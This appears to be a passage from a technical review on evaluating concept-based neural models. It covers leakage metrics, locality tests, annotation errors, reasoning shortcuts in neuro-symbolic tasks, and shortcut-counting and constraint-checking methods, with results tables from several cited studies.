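| Flat shapes (dSprites) | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3D shapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs. OIS varied too much between repeated evaluations of the same model to separate the models in each pair, because each evaluation trains new networks. For hard models, CTL and ICL were close to 0, but OIS was about as high as for the leaky models.

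Across a larger set of models and eight datasets, the correlation with lost accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL and −0.06 to 0.82 for OIS. CTL had a higher correlation than OIS on every dataset, but ICL had a slightly lower one than OIS on three. Lost accuracy is also an imperfect benchmark, since a model can leak without losing accuracy.

The new scores can also miss leakage. They consider one concept or one pair at a time, so they would not detect the pedestrian information split between the red-light and green-light scores. Because CTL replaces negative values with 0, a concept that loses some of its own information about the label can gain the same amount through leakage without changing the score. Mutual information is also hard to estimate for concepts represented by long vectors, and Parisini and colleagues had to drop the comparison with true values for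 such models.

A leakage score near 0 doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL and ICL for four architectures, from one training run each.

| Architecture | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic model (a distribution for each concept) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
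| Energy-based model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has the best scores because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so the concepts don't have to carry label information.

### Changing irrelevant parts of the image

Impurity scores measure what information a concept's score contains on ordinary images, but not which part of the image the score depends on. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a concept's prediction stays the same when everything outside the relevant region changes. The simplest images in the paper contain one to eight objects in fixed positions, each a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent, so the object on the right doesn't help a model classify the one on the left.

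For each concept, the researchers kept the relevant object unchanged and searched for the pixel changes elsewhere that most shifted the concept's predicted probability. They call the average shift "locality leakage". All the models had perfect concept accuracy, yet locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every model and above 0.9 in those with seven layers. Neither OIS nor NIS revealed this leakage on the images with two objects, where OIS was only 0.05 to 0.10 and NIS was 0.41 to 0.47 at every depth.

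The altered images can look unlike any the model would be given in use, so Raman and colleagues also tried a milder test, covering parts of the image. The table shows the average change in a concept's predicted probability.

| Images | Model | Covering the concept's own region | Covering another concept's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and squares | Standard, seven layers | 0.500 | 0.052 |
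| | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds (CUB) | Standard, seven layers | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday objects (COCO) | Standard, seven layers | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On the triangles and squares, the standard model reacted about ten times as strongly to covering the right object as to covering the wrong one. So it normally relies on the right object, even though its locality leakage was 1.0, the maximum. The concept embedding model's locality leakage was lower, at 0.72, but it reacted almost equally to covering either object. Raman and colleagues recommend concept embedding models for respecting locality, but this result is evidence against that recommendation.

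The bird results are more worrying because they do not depend on specially designed pixel patterns. Covering a bird's tail often left the prediction for tail colour unchanged, apparently because the model inferred it from the rest of the body. This can help when the tail is hidden, but it means the prediction is not evidence that the model detected the tail.

The researchers measured another kind of sensitivity, the largest difference in a concept's predicted probability between images that had the same true value for that concept but differed in other ways. When the training data included half of the available concept combinations instead of a quarter, the average of this difference fell to 0.06 for images with eight objects and 0.14 for birds and everyday objects.

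### Reducing leakage or making it harmless

The experiments by Parisini and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce leakage. Increasing λ reduced leakage up to a point but did not eliminate it in soft models, and very high values sometimes increased it again. Leakage was also lower when the models passed on probabilities instead of unbounded scores. Removing some annotated concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear inference layer for a nonlinear rule increased it in seven of nine. In both cases, the missing information can reach the label only through the concept scores.

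Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, instead penalised the information that the concepts contain about the input, while still rewarding information about the label. The table gives results on CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, for one of their two versions of the penalty.

| Model | OIS without penalty | OIS with penalty | NIS without penalty | NIS with penalty |
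|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, parts trained separately | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.652 | 0.649 |
| Soft, parts trained together | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.663 | 0.623 |
| Concept embedding model trained with interventions | 0.087 | 0.061 | 0.754 | 0.713 |

Label accuracy also rose slightly, from 70.8% to 72.6% for the soft model. But these figures are weak evidence of reduced leakage. The hard model should have no leakage, yet its OIS is 0.038, so the soft model's fall to 0.020 must partly reflect something else. The soft model's scores without the penalty are also identical, including the margins of error, to those that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published for their clean set of artificial scores. One set of results comes from bird photographs and the other from five synthetic concepts, so the match suggests a copying error, which would make this model's improvement unreliable. CTL and ICL would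 test the method better.

Eliminating leakage may not always be desirable. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept sets are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage cannot be accurate. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

- Sufficiency: the additional information covers everything in the input that helps predict the label but is missing from the annotated concepts.
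- Localisation: the information about each concept that matters for the label is in the part of the representation that users change when they correct the concept.

To encourage this, he adds a loss that penalizes wrong labels when all concepts are set to their true values. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, he compared a model that had 500 extra unlabelled activations with one that had no leakage. The leaky model had higher label accuracy (73% versus 48%) but almost the same concept AUROC (0.937 versus 0.939). For each bird species, about 4.3 of the five largest weights in the two inference layers belonged to the same concepts. Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.0.

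Parisini and colleagues describe a case in which hidden information would be dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts don't cover. If the score for tumour grade also encodes information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly change that information too. Storing it in separate activations avoids this problem, but the doctor still can't see everything the recommendation depends on.

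Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that correcting concepts can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. An inference layer can learn to combine a wrong concept with the additional activations in a way that gives the right answer, and correcting the concept alone then breaks that combination.

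The researchers also tested this on CUB, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all the concepts slightly improved the predictions on average. But when they corrected the concepts one at a time in random order, the label loss rose above its starting value at some point in 91.2% of the sequences. Adding a penalty for corrections that increase the loss reduced this to 51.4%, and label accuracy stayed at 78%. The remaining increases were mostly small, with the average worst increase falling from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

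## Whether good scores show that a concept is faithfully encoded

A network encodes a concept faithfully if it represents the concept with its intended meaning, keeps it apart from other concepts and uses it as such. Suppose a driving model has an accuracy and F1 close to 1 for "pedestrian", and its concepts show no collapse (Cls). To conclude that it encodes pedestrians faithfully, one needs four premises:

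1. The annotations are right.
2. The test set covers the combinations of concepts that matter.
3. The readout reflects the network and not the probe.
4. The network uses the concept as its name suggests.

### Annotation errors and foundation models

Random annotation errors make good models look worse than they are. If an annotator mislabels a yes-or-no concept in a random 10% of images, a perfect model has a measured accuracy of 90%. F1 falls further when the concept is rare. Suppose a concept is present in 5% of images and the annotator mislabels a random 5% of images. Half of the annotated occurrences are then false, and a perfect model has a measured accuracy of 95% but a measured F1 of 0.66.

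An evaluator who knows the annotator's error rate e can correct for random errors. If the model's mistakes are independent of the annotator's, the model's true accuracy is (s − e) / (1 − 2e), where s is the measured accuracy. With e = 0.10, a measured accuracy of 86% corresponds to a true accuracy of 95%.

Errors that the model and the annotator share are more dangerous because they raise the scores. The table shows what happens with ten equally common digits if the annotator mistakes every 1 for a 0.

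| Model | Accuracy and Cls with correct annotations | Accuracy and Cls with the faulty annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every digit correctly | 1 / 0 | 0.90 / 0 |
| Reads both 0 and 1 as 0 | 0.90 / 0.1 | 1 / 0 |

The faulty annotations make the merged model look perfect and the correct one look worse. The collapse goes undetected because the 1 is missing from both the annotations and the predictions.

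Training and test annotations are likely to share errors when both come from the same foundation model, a large pretrained model such as CLIP. Researchers use these annotations because human ones are expensive, but Bortolotti and colleagues call them potentially unreliable. A concept model can learn the foundation model's mistakes and score well by repeating them, so a high F1 shows only that the two models agree. A second foundation model is only a partial check, since models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

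The best remedy is to have people annotate a random sample of the test images. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. Rare concepts need extra images in which either the model or the annotator marks the concept as present. People also need clear instructions on what to label. The human annotations in BDD-OIA, for example, leave out visible pedestrians who did not affect the driver's decision.

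### Combinations missing from the test set

Marconato and colleagues point out that a model can predict every concept correctly in the combinations it trained on and still mispredict them in new combinations. An ordinary test set may contain too few new combinations to reveal the problem.

SDD-OIA, for example, has 1,464 test images. If one image in 500 shows a pedestrian crossing at a red light, the test set contains about three such scenes. A model that misses the pedestrian in all three loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on that concept. Three correct answers would also be weak evidence, because a model that misreads 63% of such scenes still has a 5% chance of getting all three right.

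Testing all two million combinations of 21 concepts is impractical, but testing every pair is realistic. If the concepts varied independently and were each present in half of the images, 400 images would show each of the four combinations of any pair about 100 times. In real driving scenes, concepts are correlated, so some combinations appear less often. Synthetic data can reduce the correlations, although some combinations, such as a clear road with an obstacle on it, remain impossible.

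### A readout no better than chance

Control tasks and small probes help show that a probe has not learned the concept by itself. A readout can also miss concepts the network has, which can be just as misleading.

Bortolotti and colleagues read the concepts of an ordinary network with TCAV at every layer. The table gives the range of accuracy across layers.

| Task | Layers | Concept accuracy | Random guessing |
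|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | 4 | 11% to 12% | 10% |
| Kand-Logic | 7 | 33% to 35% | 33% |
| SDD-OIA | 8 | 46% to 50% | 50% |

On SDD-OIA, the network predicted the labels with an F1 of 0.93, so it must have extracted a good deal of information about the scenes. But the TCAV readings were no better than chance on average, even in the last hidden layer. They would look much the same if the network had excellent concepts and TCAV failed to read them. The collapse score, Cls, rose from 0.19 in the first layer to 0.43 in the last, but this doesn't show that the network gradually merged its concepts, because the readings were at chance level.

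Before interpreting a low score, evaluators can try the same readout on a similar network trained with full concept annotations. If the score is low there too, the problem is in the readout.

### Correct concepts with the wrong rule

Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) show that teaching a model the right concepts doesn't guarantee that it uses them correctly. They trained a concept bottleneck model to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, leaving out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. They gave some versions annotations for all the digits, and for some they trained the inference layer directly on true digits paired with the right answers.

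To score the inference layer separately, the researchers gave it the true digits instead of the learned ones.

| Additional training | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, omitted pairs | Inference layer F1, familiar pairs | Inference layer F1, omitted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Inference layer only | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Digits only | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
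| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

With annotated digits alone, label F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.40 on the omitted pairs. A test of concept accuracy could not have revealed the cause, which was the inference layer. Its F1 was only 0.31 even when it received the true digits.

In a neuro-symbolic model with fixed rules, the concepts can affect the label only through those rules, so the fourth premise is much safer to assume. For ordinary networks and models that learn their inference layer, the premise needs separate evidence. The energy-based model with almost no measured leakage is an extreme case, since it predicts the label without using its concepts.

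### New traffic rules for five models

Models with higher concept scores seem to cope worse when the rules change in the ambulance test on SDD-OIA, where a car may cross red lights in an emergency. They should cope better if the scores measure faithful encoding well. Bortolotti and colleagues tested five models, training each one ten times.

| Model | Concept F1 | Cls | Label F1, original rules | Label F1, new rules | Change |
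|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 | −0.10 |
| Ordinary network | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.47 | −0.46 |
| CLIP | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.09 |

The bottleneck model has the best concept F1 and the worst label F1 under the new rules, while CLIP has the worst concept F1 and the best label F1. This refutes the claim that a higher concept F1 always means better performance under new rules across architectures, but it does not show that better concepts are useless or harmful.

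The models differ in too many other ways. Only the bottleneck model had concept annotations, about 700 examples covering nine concepts, which explains its high concept F1. It also had the lowest label F1 under the original rules, which the researchers attribute to its linear inference layer. It ranks third by the size of the drop.

The concept scores of CLIP and the ordinary network are unreliable because they come from TCAV. For a concept present in 38% of images, guessing by coin toss would give an F1 of 0.43, the same as CLIP's score.

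The meaning of "new rules" is also unclear for the models without replaceable rules. CLIP scored 0.81 and the ordinary network scored 0.47, but both were good at the original task, so their scores should have been similar if they had kept applying the old rules to similar images. The new images may have differed from the training images in ways that CLIP's pretraining helped it handle.

The comparison also covers only five models. The rank correlation between concept F1 and label F1 under the new rules is −0.7, but five randomly ordered models would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, 23% of the time. Only DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks use fixed rules and output their concepts directly. Their concept scores differ by 0.03, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs.

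A better experiment would be to train one neuro-symbolic architecture many times with different amounts of concept annotation, then replace its rules and compare concept F1 with label F1 across the runs. Everything except the concepts would stay the same.

### Changing or erasing a concept

Interventions directly test whether a network uses a concept. In a bottleneck model, an evaluator can set "red light" and "pedestrian" to each of the four possible combinations and check whether the output follows the traffic rules. If changing "pedestrian" from absent to present never changes the output on an otherwise clear road, the model does not use the concept as its name implies, even if it predicts the concept accurately.

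In an ordinary network, the evaluator has to change the activations instead, which makes the results harder to interpret. The language-model features that Mueller and colleagues tested each seemed specific to one concept, but changing one feature often affected many concepts. The researchers also divided the effect of a concept value's own feature by the combined effect of the features for other concepts. The average ratio was between 0.23 and 0.76, so the other features together usually had more influence.

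If changing a feature has no effect, the network may still use the concept, because the evaluator may have changed the wrong feature. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that the features that best detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output.

Erasing a concept has similar problems. If the network stores the concept in several places, removing one copy may not change the output, as with the gender direction in BERT. Erasure can also change the output even when the network does not use the erased concept. In the earlier example of overlapping directions, a red light adds (1, 0) to the activations and a pedestrian adds (0.8, 0.6). Suppose the network reports a pedestrian whenever 0.8 × the first value + 0.6 × the second exceeds 0.9.

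| Image contains | Score before erasure | Score after erasing the red-light direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Red light | 0.80 | 0 |
| Pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Both | 1.80 | 0.36 |

Before the erasure, the network detects every pedestrian with no false alarms. After the evaluator removes only the red-light direction, the network misses every pedestrian. Someone who looked only at the output might conclude that the network needs red lights to recognise pedestrians.

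An erasure test is more convincing if the output changes only where the concept should matter, other concepts remain readable, and erasing a random direction has little effect. Even then, the test shows that the network uses the erased information, but not that this information exactly matches the concept the annotator intended.

### Disagreement between separately trained models

Disagreement between separately trained models is a sign of wrong concepts, and detecting it requires no annotations. Agreement, however, is only weak evidence that the concepts are right. Suppose two solutions fit the labels. If each run is equally likely to learn either one, five runs will all agree only 6% of the time. If each run has a 95% chance of learning the same one, all five will agree 77% of the time, and the solution they favour may be the shortcut.

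BEARS, the ensemble method from 2024, addresses this by training extractors one after another and rewarding each for differing from the earlier ones. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues supports this approach by showing that, in probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, every uncertain shortcut is a mixture of definite ones. Averaging models that learned different shortcuts therefore produces uncertainty about the affected concepts but not the others, so users can see which concepts to distrust.

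Encouraging disagreement can lower both label and concept scores. In their 2025 paper, Bortolotti and colleagues tested a version of BEARS on ordinary digit addition, which has no shortcuts when the extractor processes each digit separately. Compared with the same system without the ensemble, label F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.76 and concept F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.87.

An unclear image can also make an ensemble uncertain. To separate this from disagreement between the models, an evaluator can subtract the average entropy of the individual models from the entropy of their average prediction. The difference is one bit when two models assign full probability to different values, and zero when both split their probability evenly between the same two values. If the models learn their own inference layers, the evaluator first has to match concept names across models, since harmless renaming would otherwise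 look like disagreement.

### Counting shortcuts before training

Whether a task allows shortcuts depends on its rules, its training data and the extractor's design, so one can look for them before training a model. The program *countrss*, which Bortolotti and colleagues included in rsbench, does this in four steps:

1. Describe a possible concept remapping as a table of zeros and ones that assigns a learned value to every true value.
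2. Exclude remappings that the extractor could not learn, for example because it processes each digit separately.
3. Require that the rules give the right label for every concept combination in the training data.
4. Use a model counter, a program that counts the solutions of a logical formula, to find how many tables remain.

A count of 1 means that only the correct reading fits. Any higher count means that shortcuts exist.

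The researchers demonstrated this on two rules for three bits. AND gives 1 only if all the bits are 1, and XOR gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

| Training data | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| Only 111 | 48 | 192 |
| Only one other combination | 336 | 192 |

These figures include the correct reading and match a hand count in which each learned bit depends on a different true bit. There are six ways to pair the bits, and each learned bit can copy its true bit, invert it, always be 0 or always be 1, which gives 6 × 4³ = 384 candidates. With complete data, AND allows only the six reorderings, while XOR also allows inverting any two bits, for a total of 6 × 4 = 24. With a single example, half of the 384 candidates give the right XOR.

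The count grows much faster if the extractor processes all the bits together. If M combinations share a label, the extractor can read each as any of the M, which allows Mᴹ readings for that label. An XOR of four bits has eight combinations for each label, which gives 8⁸ × 8⁸, or about 280 trillion readings. With a separate extractor for each bit, only eight remain. Each combination missing from the training data doubles the joint extractor's count, because the extractor can then read it as any of 16 combinations instead of eight.

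A high count means that a task allows many shortcuts, but it doesn't predict whether a trained model will learn one, since some shortcuts are much easier to learn than others. The method also requires that the image determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label. It works for every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA, the one with real driving images.

### Checking that no shortcut exists

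Developers can check whether a task is safe without counting every shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) writes the rules and training sums as constraints, excludes the intended reading, and searches for any other reading that satisfies them. If the search finds none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind the method covers. The paper uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to listing all solutions.

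Deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to verify once found, but no known method can quickly prove in every case that none exist. The searches on eight rsbench tasks still took less than a second each, though Takemura and colleagues stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts.

| Task | Shortcuts, all readings | Shortcuts, one-to-one readings only |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 1 |
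| MNAdd-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| Digit equations | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR (3D objects) | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kand-Logic, simplified | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
| BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA | at least 10,000 each | at least 10,000 each |

The paper's main analysis considers only one-to-one readings, which exclude mergers, so it can label a task "shortcut-free" when the task still has shortcuts that merge concepts. MNAdd-Half, for example, has no shortcuts under this restriction, but it has two that each merge a pair of digits. Developers should rely on the shortcut count for all readings, because neuro-symbolic models often merge concepts in practice.

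In MNAdd-EvenOdd, a model's readings of 4 and 9 determine all its other readings. Each of the two can be any number from 4 to 9, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible sets of readings, one of which is correct. The other 35 are shortcuts, and 34 of them merge digits. In the remaining one, the model keeps the digits distinct but reads even digits as odd and odd digits as even.

Checking only whether any two concepts can be swapped can miss other rearrangements that the rules allow. Takemura and colleagues give the example of three values arranged in a circle, where the rules specify only which value follows which. Shifting all three by one place satisfies the rules, even though swapping any two breaks them.

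When the check finds shortcuts, a second algorithm fixes the meaning of one concept value at a time until no shortcuts remain. One value was enough for MNAdd-Half and two for MNAdd-EvenOdd. BDD-OIA needed all 21 concepts, which amounts to full annotation, and the algorithm failed on SDD-OIA within its limit of 100 steps. These driving results may be too pessimistic, because the researchers used only two to eight artificial examples for each task outside the digit tasks, and more training data can rule out shortcuts but not add them. For the same reason, a count of zero shortcuts on a few examples would still hold for a larger dataset that includes them.

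### When correct labels imply correct concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no deterministic shortcuts, a model that predicts the labels as well as possible must also have the correct concepts. A deterministic shortcut is one that always gives the same reading to the same concept combination. If the model learns its own inference layer, the concepts may have different names, but the inference layer must undo the renaming.

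The result depends on several assumptions:

- The image determines the value of every concept, so nothing important is hidden or ambiguous.
- The concepts determine the label, and the image has no other influence on it.
- The model reaches the best possible fit to the whole data distribution, not just to a limited sample.
- Hedging doesn't help: if a model divides its probability between two concept combinations with different labels, it becomes less certain of the label.

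The last assumption, that hedging never helps, excludes uncertain shortcuts. An uncertain reading is a mixture of definite ones, and under this assumption it can predict every label with certainty only if each of those definite readings would too. Each must then be either the correct reading or a deterministic shortcut, so if there are no deterministic shortcuts, only the correct reading is left.

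DeepProbLog meets this condition. If its probability is split equally between 0 + 1 and 0 + 2, it gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of one half each. An inference layer that adds up the average value of each digit does not meet it, because a model could divide its probability equally between 0 and 2 for every image of a 1. The average would be 1 and every sum would be correct, even though the model gave the digit 1 no probability.

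The researchers compared digit addition, which has no shortcuts in their setup, with predicting whether the sum is odd, which has many. None of the models in the table had concept annotations.

| Model | Sum: label F1 | Sum: concept F1 | Odd or even: label F1 | Odd or even: concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog with fixed rules | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| DeepProbLog with learned rules | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
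| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Self-explaining neural network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

On addition, the first three models learned the digits about as well as the sums. The self-explaining network, which does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, predicted the sums well but had a concept F1 of 0.80. On the odd-or-even task, every model had a label F1 of at least 0.90 but a concept F1 below 0.50.

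The assumption of a perfect fit matters in practice. Annotating every 4 and 9 rules out all the shortcuts in MNAdd-EvenOdd, but in the prototype study, DeepProbLog still misread the digits when trained with these annotations. It also had not fitted the labels well, so the theorem did not apply. A check before training can show that the labels and annotations determine the concepts, but developers still have to confirm that the trained model fits those labels and annotations.

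### Why the theorem does not cover ordinary networks

An ordinary network has no fixed rule connecting its concepts to its labels, so we can't check a possible concept remapping against one. Even in models with a separate inference layer, learning the rule adds many shortcuts. For the odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues counted 64 shortcuts when the rule was fixed and about 100,000 when the model had to learn it.

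An ordinary network also does not have to represent the concepts. A neuro-symbolic model must assign a value to each digit before adding them, but an ordinary network can map the whole image directly to one of 19 sums. Its last hidden layer may represent 4 + 1 and 3 + 2 identically, in which case no probe on that layer could recover the digits, even though the network would predict every sum correctly. This would not be a reasoning shortcut in the theorem's sense, because the network never assigned values to the digits.

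In addition, the theorem concerns the concepts that a model passes to its inference layer, whereas a probe's output is a separate prediction that the network may never use. For language models, there is usually no complete list of concepts that determines the next word, so the assumption that concepts determine the label also fails. Takemura and colleagues exclude systems without explicit rules, and Bortolotti and colleagues leave general neural networks and language models to future work.

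For these networks, evaluators have to support each premise with experiments. This means checking the annotations, testing new combinations of concepts, confirming that the readouts work on networks with known concepts, and testing whether interventions change the output as expected. These tests can make faithful encoding more plausible for the inputs they cover, but unlike a complete search over explicit rules, they cannot rule out every alternative.
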